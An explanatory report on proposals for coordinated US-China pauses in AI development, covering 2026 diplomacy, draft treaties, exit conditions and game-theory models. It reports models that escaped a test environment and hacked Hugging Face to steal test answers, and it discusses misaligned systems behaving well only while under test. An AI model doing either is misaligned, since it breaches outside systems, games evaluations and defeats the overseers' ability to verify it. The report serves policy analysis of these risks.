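# The stability of coordinated pauses in AI development

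## What is a coordinated pause, and where do talks about one stand?

A coordinated pause in AI development is a mutual commitment by two or more states, called its parties, to halt specified AI development at the same time. The parties agree beforehand on an exit condition, which is the research result or other finding that will end the pause. Discussion centres on the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Every other state is called a third country, whether or not it joins the pause. No such pause exists as of December 2026. American and Chinese officials have talked about AI risk for much of the year and have agreed on a dialogue and an emergency channel, but not on any limit to what either country may build.

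A company or state that stops on its own makes a unilateral pause. The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic did so briefly in the summer of 2026. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), both stopped training new models after internal models had hacked outside sites, and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. Their competitors did not have to stop. A slowdown, which people in the industry now tend to call "pacing", lowers the speed of development without halting it. A permanent ban has no exit condition, but some proposals described as prohibitions do have one. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task) until scientists broadly agreed that the work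 was safe and the public strongly supported it. That proposal is a pause with a demanding exit condition.

Earlier writers used the phrase for pauses by companies. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that developers of the most capable models tie a pause to tests for dangerous abilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities. Such an agreement could violate antitrust law, and it would not bind companies that declined to sign. The discussion has moved to states mainly because governments can bind every developer in their territory.

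### The inputs to AI progress

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly running examples through a large mathematical function and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. The model's capability depends mainly on compute, algorithms and data.

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI, and it comes from specialised chips. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations, and a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Algorithms are the methods for training and running a model. A better algorithm reaches the same ability with fewer operations, so improving algorithms can partly substitute for adding chips. Data is the material a model learns from, including text, images, computer code and, increasingly, the output of other models. The American government accuses Chinese laboratories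 of copying more advanced American systems by training on their output, a practice known as distillation.

A government could freeze chips far more easily than algorithms or data, because chips fill buildings and draw a great deal of electricity. A new algorithm may be a page of code, and data is easy to copy. If two states halted only large training runs, their researchers could still look for methods that need fewer chips.

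Until recently people did nearly all of that looking. An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that do the research themselves. A more capable system does better AI research, which produces a still more capable system, and the cycle repeats. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as AI taking over meaningful parts of the design and training of its successors, with each generation potentially building the next faster than humans could. How fast the loop would run is uncertain, since experiments still require compute and each further improvement may be harder to find. Developers still take the prospect seriously. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI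 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). People used to write that code, though coding is only part of research.

### Why two rivals might stop together

One motive for a joint halt is fear of losing control of AI systems. Misalignment is the risk that a system's goals or behaviour diverge from what its developers intended, perhaps in ways that appear only once the system has more autonomy. Nolan describes an example that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Two of the company's models broke out of a closed test environment, used a previously unknown flaw to reach the open internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. In an intelligence explosion, a far more capable system might do something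 similar when its developers understood it much less well.

The other motive is fear of a rival's lead. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Chinese officials have a similar fear. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026) that Beijing first treated Mythos as hype, then came to worry that American firms would keep such tools from China while Chinese telecom and logistics networks were exposed to them. Lee adds that Beijing sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so it has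 reasons to want both firmer rules and faster development.

Countries that fear losing control of AI have a reason to stop developing it, but fear of a rival's lead discourages them from stopping first. A joint halt would address both fears, since neither country would build the dangerous system or gain on the other during the halt. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Chinese Communist Party may see the greatest danger in an American company rushing out a model that the company cannot control, because the resulting chaos could threaten the party's rule. The think tank infers this from the party's interests, and the inference is consistent with President Xi Jinping's public insistence that AI stay under human control.

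A pause would need more than shared fear to last. To join, each government must expect to do better under a mutual halt than in a continued race. It must also be confident that the others are complying. The methods that provide this confidence are called verification. They range from inspections and monitoring equipment in data centres to national technical means, which are tools such as satellites and signals interception that a state can use without the other's permission. The hardest violation to find would be a secret project, meaning prohibited AI development that one party hides from the rest. Finally, the parties need a response to violations that is severe or effective enough to weigh in the decision of a government tempted to cheat. Any one of these conditions can be missing while the others are present. Two governments could sincerely dread the same technology and still fail to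 maintain a pause because neither can monitor the other's data centres, and excellent monitoring would achieve little if detected violations had no consequences.

### The diplomatic record in 2026

American and Chinese officials held a formal dialogue on AI in May 2024, and later that year the two countries agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Formal talks on AI risk then stopped for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026), from the newsletter aisafetychina. They resumed after President Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, soon after the Mythos disclosure. China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and Bessent counted talks on "AI protocols" among the meeting's most important achievements. The White House's official list of outcomes, *President Donald J. Trump Secures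 Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, rare earths and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI.

Bessent's aim in May was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". An agreement on this would limit who could use a model but leave both states free to build whatever they liked. On 14 May, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that he had also told CNBC it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead. He said this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails. Some Chinese specialists had modest expectations too. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and recommended narrow projects, such as technical exchanges on safety testing and a channel for AI incidents. Four months later, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks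 produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two sides had still signed nothing on guardrails.

AI developers and their employees pushed for something closer to a pause. Axios reported that on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. On 28 July employees of several competing companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for coordinating one. They did not ask anyone to stop, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted to have the option later.

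The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,300 by September. They included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), credits its success to careful wording that let people agree to prepare even if they disagreed about how urgent the danger was. A tally by Andrew Trask, which Mowshowitz reproduces, puts the signatories at about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Anthropic heavily over-represented. So the letter is good evidence of what many senior researchers fear, but weaker evidence of what the whole workforce thinks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research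 Institute, a group that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction, thought its drafters had played down the danger to win signatures.

"We can't pause," Bessent said on 8 September. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress points out that his reason is a claim about China, so the American position might change if China were willing to pause, though the Center concedes it might not. Chinese signals were mixed. Around the start of the month the state broadcaster, China Central Television, published a post that many observers read as Beijing's terms for the coming talks. The broadcaster called for a distinction between genuine security threats and ordinary technological competition, and for proof that any rules would bind American companies too. Neither condition is an offer to halt anything, but a pause would have to meet both.

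A week after Bessent's remark, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that the administration was willing to discuss shared risks after all. Officials met the following weekend. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted the talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails at the time. When the presidents met at the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

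The summit produced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The two official announcements, both in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so an American official who uses the term does not necessarily mean systems that surpass human experts. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

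Within days, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, set a limit on the dialogue between the US and China. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as writing that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejecting any "globalist scheme of control". An incident channel is compatible with that limit, but a pause that put foreign inspectors in American data centres would be much harder to reconcile with it.

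In a speech in New York on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same site's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, though without defining it specifically. Washington had tightened restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China just before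 the meeting.

The most specific commitment to come out of Shenzhen concerns military use of AI. Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted eight days later that neither government had explained how this would work. Even full compliance would not limit AI development, because the agreement covers only how armed forces use AI. At the end of the month Britain announced that it would seek a wider "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI during its 2027 presidency of the G20.

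None of this is a pause, because neither government has promised to halt or slow any AI development. They also have not agreed on a verification system that could check such a promise, and the equipment for verification is at an early stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* (Amodo, 2026) describes a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips, in which devices tap the network traffic so that a checker can recompute parts of the work and compare the results. This is meant to let an outsider confirm a narrow claim without seeing the model, for instance that certain chips are only running a finished model and not training a new one. Amodo builds such hardware and has an interest in the demand for it, but it is restrained about the field's progress. It says research teams are still working on basic components and pilots, and need governments and companies to tell them which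 claims matter most.

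## What would be halted, and what would end the pause?

Verification equipment can only check a rule that the parties have already written down, and proposals for a pause differ widely on what that rule should be. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that would stop nearly all progress in general-purpose AI, perhaps for decades. Their draft reflects the institute's fear of human extinction. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit group of forecasters, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China let AI improve up to a shared limit and raise that limit together. A month later AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposed a slowdown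 that American and Chinese inspectors would enforce from inside the leading companies.

### What stops and what continues

Scher and colleagues sort training runs by the number of operations they use.

| Size of the training run | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Developers may go ahead without reporting it |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers submit code and data beforehand, use only methods from an approved list, and wait for written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
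| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | A ban, with exceptions that either power can veto |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | A ban, with the same exceptions |

Sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to reach the lowest of these limits and about two years to reach the highest, 10²⁴ FLOP. Even the highest is below the 2025 frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. New models would therefore be smaller than many that people already use. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training operations instead.

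A limit on the size of training runs would not stay effective for long by itself. Better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given ability about threefold each year. If that continued, after a little over four years a run too small to report would produce a model as capable as one that had once required a forbidden run. So the draft also bans research into more efficient training, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and better AI chips. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

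The draft is lenient towards existing models because of a judgement in August 2025 that running them could do little to bring superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues warn that once a system can automate a large part of AI research, a pause has to restrict its use as well as its training. By June 2026, Anthropic's model was writing most of the company's code, so the 2025 judgement already looks doubtful.

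Plan A would forbid much less. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, its parties would first stop all new training while they declared their chips and negotiated. Training would then resume under a ceiling on capability. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog Astral Codex Ten that both countries would raise the ceiling at the same rate from the early 2030s, then hold it near the level of the most gifted humans in the mid-2030s. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 with the deal, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, and in 2030 without it.

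Throughout those years the parties would prohibit an intelligence explosion. Companies could keep selling AI services and the world's stock of chips would keep growing, but developers would have to publish their research so that any government could spot dangerous work and ask for a ban. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* summarizes the idea in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Plan A is therefore mostly a slowdown, with a pause at the start and a longer one when AI is near human level.

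Inspectors in the AI Frontiers proposal could enforce many rules, such as bans on AI systems launching training runs, caps on how long those systems work unsupervised, or limits on post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one. Post-training would remain legal for approved purposes, such as medicine or making a model harder to trick, as long as it did not make the model much more capable in general. The proposal leaves the choice of rules to governments and sets no condition for ending the pause, though it expects inspections to support "many years of delay".

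### Who decides that the pause is over?

Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reproduces questions that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, put to people who want a pause in March 2026. He asked what exactly the parties must achieve before they restart, who judges whether they have achieved it, and what happens if they disagree. He also asked whether the two governments would have to stop money and researchers from leaving for third countries, and pointed out that autocracies commonly use such controls.

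Scher and colleagues leave open the criterion for ending the pause. They suggest waiting until alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build it. Governments could add their own conditions, for example on unemployment.

The treaty is clear about who decides when the pause ends. It has no end date, and only its executive council can amend it. The United States and China each hold a veto on the council, so the pause continues unless both agree to end it. A party that wants to restart development can withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it must hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. No government would find that attractive, and one determined to restart might refuse to comply.

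Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, so a disagreement would go differently. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, describes a hypothetical case in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The deal has run well for several years when a new American president who favours faster AI takes office. Alignment researchers have made real progress, and some American companies announce that they can now build superintelligence safely. China, Russia and several European countries are not convinced. If they are frightened enough, the deal gives them a way to destroy American computing capacity, though they would probably lose their own. If they are merely uneasy, Kokotajlo expects the United States to assume they won't act and go ahead.

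The draft treaty gives the decision to restart to the more cautious of the two great powers, while Plan A tends to give it to the less cautious one unless its rivals fear a disaster. A veto tempts a government to block the restart for reasons unrelated to safety, such as keeping a rival from using its larger stock of chips. Without a veto, each government has to consider that the other might leave the pause first, and it may start preparing to leave as well.

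### Why "alignment is solved" is hard to test

The obvious condition for ending a pause is that researchers have solved alignment, but this would be hard to verify by testing. Kokotajlo points out that a system which had realised it was misaligned might behave well for as long as it was under test. If lengthy tests of a capable system found nothing wrong, the results would therefore fit either a safe system or a deceptive one. Developers usually improve a product by watching it fail, but here the most serious failures might stay hidden until nobody could correct them.

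Under a strict pause, the parties also have to judge a claim about systems far more capable than any they may build, so all their evidence comes from weaker ones. Plan A's long hold near human level would let researchers study systems closer to the dangerous kind, which would narrow this gap but not close it. Astral Codex Ten notes that a method good enough for trusting human-level systems might still fail on superintelligence. The parties would therefore need separate definitions of "solved" for the two levels.

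Safety research can also make AI more capable. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues published a way of training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour, largely with safety in mind. OpenAI later used the approach to turn a language model into ChatGPT. A pause that allowed all safety research might therefore allow a good deal of ordinary progress, but banning all of it would prevent the pause from ever reaching its exit condition. The AI Frontiers rule, under which safety training may continue if general ability stays roughly level, would settle the simple cases. It would be much harder to apply to Plan A's main method, having enormous numbers of human-level AI systems work on alignment, because a system that can do that could probably help to design a more powerful successor.

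Kokotajlo accepts that a company might disguise the training of a superintelligence as harmless alignment work, and that visiting auditors might not notice. He proposes publishing the activity logs of research data centres in real time, so that rival companies and foreign governments, which have a strong incentive to complain, can also read them.

The first party to make the decisive advance might be tempted to keep it secret. Announcing it would release everyone from the pause at the same time. Secrecy would let that party build superintelligence, in a way it believed was safe, while its rivals remained paused. The temptation grows with the quality of the result, because a government that doubted its own solution would have less reason to risk using it.

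Compulsory publication would remove most of that advantage, but it would also spread any dangerous shortcut. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted strict limits on publishing AI research, with American and Chinese officials constantly present in each other's laboratories. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and either could secretly run it. The pause would survive that discovery only if each government feared misalignment enough to refuse to use the algorithm, even when it suspected the other of using it.

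### Dates, panels, votes and stages

A fixed end date avoids all these judgements, and governments may accept a halt more readily if they know when it will finish. But the date has no connection with safety, and the parties would probably spend the final months preparing to restart as fast as they could. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short.

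A date is more useful as a deadline for review. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. If a pause lapses unless the parties agree at the deadline to renew it, either power can end it by refusing, whereas if it continues unless they agree to end it, either power can prolong it.

A panel of experts could weigh technical evidence that ministers cannot, but experts disagree about the danger. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A panel's verdict would therefore depend heavily on who chose its members, and the American and Chinese governments would both want to choose them. Panels are better suited to narrow questions, such as whether a particular model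 passed a particular test. The draft treaty limits its own experts' authority. The head of its technical body can change a training limit in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

A joint vote lets the two governments that could wreck the pause anyway decide when to end it. Neither has to accept a restart that it considers suicidal. But a vote doesn't supply criteria for restarting, so the governments would still need expert evidence and some agreement about what would count as enough.

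Staged release, Plan A's method, replaces one large decision with many smaller ones. The parties raise the ceiling a little, study the new systems and then decide whether to continue. With luck, mistakes appear while the systems are still weak enough to contain. But each stage is another opportunity to approve something dangerous, which Kokotajlo calls his team's "number one concern". The method also protects least at the last step, when the parties move from systems people can contain to systems they cannot.

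Of these arrangements, staged release under a joint vote looks the most workable. Each veto would block only one step, which makes it less useful to a government seeking leverage on another issue. And if things went wrong, the parties would be stopping at a level of AI they had already studied.

### Could it last too long, or end too soon?

A pause with two vetoes and no end date could continue after it stops being useful. No country may ever fully meet some of the conditions that governments might attach, such as a remedy for mass unemployment. Meanwhile, people would go without the medicines and other benefits that more capable AI would have brought. Alexander adds that the danger from AI falls as alignment research proceeds, but the accumulated danger from nuclear war and engineered pandemics rises, so delay eventually does more harm than good. He thinks that point is decades away. Kokotajlo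 is also prepared to wait, and Plan A allows its pause near human-level AI to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

The record of arms control gives more reason to expect a pause to end early. Alexander cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which broke down in 2023 over the war in Ukraine and expired in 2026. He also cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Fear of a similar collapse is the main reason the AI Futures Project prefers Plan A to a complete halt, which it calls Plan S. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the team's test for choosing between them. Plan S is better if the deal is stable and more capable systems would add little to safety research, or more danger than help. Plan A is better if the deal is fragile and the parties can safely build more capable systems early on. The team leans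 towards the second view, and thinks that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse into a new race within about a decade.

Kokotajlo grants that Plan S has one clear advantage, which is that regulators cannot wrongly approve a more capable system if nobody may build one. Under Plan A, the pause could end too early even if no signatory withdrew, because officials had believed a faulty safety argument. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. This is a personal estimate, but he is the plan's leading advocate and still considers every alternative worse.

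### Should a pause start early or late?

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and catastrophic risk, argued in a 2024 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast that willingness to pause is limited and is better used late. Researchers can do more with each month of delay late in development, when they have more advanced systems to study and can use them to do the research. Kokotajlo's guesses show how large the difference might be. He doubts that human researchers alone would solve alignment in a decade, but thinks that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, plausibly could in a few years. An early pause that seemed to achieve nothing might also leave voters unwilling to accept another.

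Waiting makes secret projects more dangerous. A project that starts from a nearly superintelligent model needs fewer chips and less time to reach superintelligence than one that starts from a weaker model. Better algorithms also spread in the meantime. If efficiency triples each year, two years of waiting would shrink the smallest chip cluster worth monitoring to a ninth of its size. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably foresee when a model will become dangerous, so governments that aim to pause at the last safe moment may well miss it.

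Diplomacy is also slow. American and Soviet negotiators needed nine years of intermittent talks to produce the START treaty of 1991. Plan A forecasts that, without a deal, superintelligence would arrive only two months after AI that outperforms top human experts. A government that waited until AI outperformed those experts before opening negotiations would almost certainly be too late.

Governments could act on both arguments by negotiating and building the means of verification early and saving the halt for later. Scher and colleagues propose a similar sequence, from transparency and confidence-building measures to the full treaty. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" also asked for this kind of preparation. But governments may have little time left to delay the halt. AI systems already do part of the research that produces their successors, so Shulman's argument is a weaker reason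 to wait in December 2026 than it was in 2024.

### How earlier pauses ended

Biologists, the US government and OpenAI have all halted research they thought might be dangerous. In each case the work resumed once there were new rules for it, without anyone first showing that it was safe.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the moratorium with guidelines that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. As Scher and colleagues note, the guidelines still prohibited some work, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The US National Institutes of Health issued official rules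 in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. Biologists widely observed the moratorium, but it lasted only about seven months and did not require any government to trust a military rival.

The American pause on gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease, lasted much longer. On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. Officials soon exempted some projects, and laboratories that did not depend on American federal money could continue. The government lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a procedure for reviewing risky proposals. The dispute continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another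 halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Its summer pause had followed what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally" (quoted in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*). OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection, and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and judged for itself that it had met them, without needing the consent of any competitor or government.

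## Why might two governments that both want a pause fail to keep it?

A pause between states lasts only while at least two governments keep choosing it, and each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, distinguishes two situations that can look the same in public.

Two governments that praise a pause could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept it than if both broke it. In an assurance game, each most prefers that both comply, and breaks the agreement only for fear that the other will. Reassurance can sustain a pause in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma each government would still be tempted to cheat.

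### How much trust does a pause need?

The payoffs in this example are illustrative. They give the value of each outcome to one government, and the other government's payoffs are the same.

| | The other government pauses | The other government races |
|---|---|---|
| **This government pauses** | 10 | 0 |
| **This government races** | 8 in one version, 12 in another | 4 |

Suppose each government values a mutual pause at 10, racing alone at 8, mutual racing at 4, and pausing alone at 0. If a government thinks the other will comply with probability p, pausing is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 4p. Pausing is therefore the better choice when p is above 2/3. This is an assurance game, and two governments that trust each other that much have no reason to cheat.

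If a government gets 12 by racing while its rival pauses, the expected value of racing is 4 + 8p, where p is the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing would be better only if p were above 2, which is impossible, so pausing is never the best choice in a single round. This version is a prisoner's dilemma. Perfect information about the rival would not help by itself, because a government certain that its rival had stopped would get 12 by racing and 10 by pausing.

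Small changes in the payoffs change the threshold a lot. If racing alone is worth 9, a government must be 80% confident that the other side will pause. If racing alone is worth 8 but a lone pauser loses 10 instead of getting nothing, the threshold is 87.5%. Fear of a mutual race lowers the threshold. When a mutual race is worth only 1, confidence of one third is enough.

Leaders who want the same things and fear the same disaster may still disagree about whether to keep a pause, because they differ on how likely a lone race is to end safely. Suppose that they value a safe, solitary victory at 16, a mutual pause at 10 and a loss of control at 0. A leader who thinks a lone race has a 50% chance of ending safely values it at 8, so he has a reason to keep the pause. A leader who puts the chance at 75% values it at 12 and would rather race. The two options are equally attractive at 62.5%. An alarming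 accident could move a government's estimate below that point, and encouraging alignment research could move it above, so good news about safety might unsettle a pause.

Each government must also guess what the other believes. If Beijing values racing alone at 8 but thinks Washington values it at 12, Beijing should expect Washington to race, and should therefore race too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and that this could goad Beijing into one. American sceptics of a pause point instead to Chinese companies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts that shortly after the 2025 call for a prohibition, the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with investments of over $53 billion. The American Enterprise Institute,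 a conservative think tank, cited this as evidence that China would gain an enormous advantage if the US stopped alone. A worried government may react to a company's roadmap as if it were the rival government's policy.

### What do formal models of an AI race find?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how many precautions to take, but precautions slow it down. The winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. Danger generally rises with the number of teams and with their hostility to one another. It can also rise when teams know exactly how capable their rivals are, because those in a close contest cut precautions to get ahead. If a pause failed, openness about capabilities could therefore make the resumed race more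 dangerous.

Roussel and colleagues give two states a simpler choice, to race or to pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. If both states consider a catastrophe terrible enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they consider it mild compared with defeat, both race, especially when they are almost level. Between these extremes, they can face an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. In another case, the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races because that caution gives it a chance to overtake.

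In this model, doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, because a government that races might take the risk for nothing. That doubt should shrink as the technology gets closer, which would make a long pause harder to keep. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call for a prohibition, but the paper's conclusion is conditional. They write that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited and argue that growing fear of AI is enlarging it.

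*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, and a government that cared only about relative capability would have no reason to want a pause. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, includes the risk of extinction but argues that states will race anyway, because everyone shares the risk while only the winner gets the prize. However, a state that stops racing removes its own contribution to the risk, which could be a large part of the total when only two states are near the frontier.

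In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify racing to superintelligence are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would bring decisive military power, a rival has reason to attack before anyone finishes building it, and losing control of it would be catastrophic. They conclude that restraint serves both powers and that the problem they face is one of trust. This would reassure a government only if it expected its rival to accept the whole argument. A rival leader could easily accept that superintelligence is powerful and still believe that his own engineers would control it.

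*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose over time how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behaviour from which neither firm gains by departing alone. When the risk is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, so firms in the same circumstances might race or hold back depending on what each expects the other to do.

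Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model of competing firms, faster safety research favours restraint but cannot by itself rule out a race, even when safety advances almost as fast as development. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its newest systems for a time builds a larger lead before its rival can respond. The firms in the model care only about profit. Governments that also counted the harm to their citizens should find restraint easier, unless they valued supremacy more than firms value profit.

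### Promises about the future

James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. No authority can enforce promises between states, so a state that expects to grow stronger cannot bind itself to honour today's terms once it has the power to demand better ones. Its rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. This can happen even when both sides are honest and understand each other's present intentions.

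When a pause changes the balance of power, it is hard for either government to prove that it will keep its promise. Beijing could not prove in advance that it would still accept a halt once Chinese companies had caught up. The United States has most of the world's advanced chips, so it could leave the pause and resume the race in the lead, and one president's promise to stay would not bind the next. The problem can also lead to violence. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that a country falling behind in a race for decisive weapons has a strong incentive to attack the leader before it is too late.

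Even defensive preparations can undermine an agreement. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis described how the steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe, and so provoke them to arm. He thought the danger was greatest when attackers have the advantage over defenders and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI may meet both conditions. A fast-moving attacker might win before the defender could respond, and a system that finds security flaws can help repair software or break into it.

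Under a pause, a prudent government would probably keep a research team and some chips ready in case the other side cheated. Its rival would see this as preparation to cheat. Each might then reduce the time it needed to restart development, until both could leave the pause within days and both knew it. The governments would still be complying, but they would have much less time to find out whether an alarm about cheating was false.

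### Inspection and espionage

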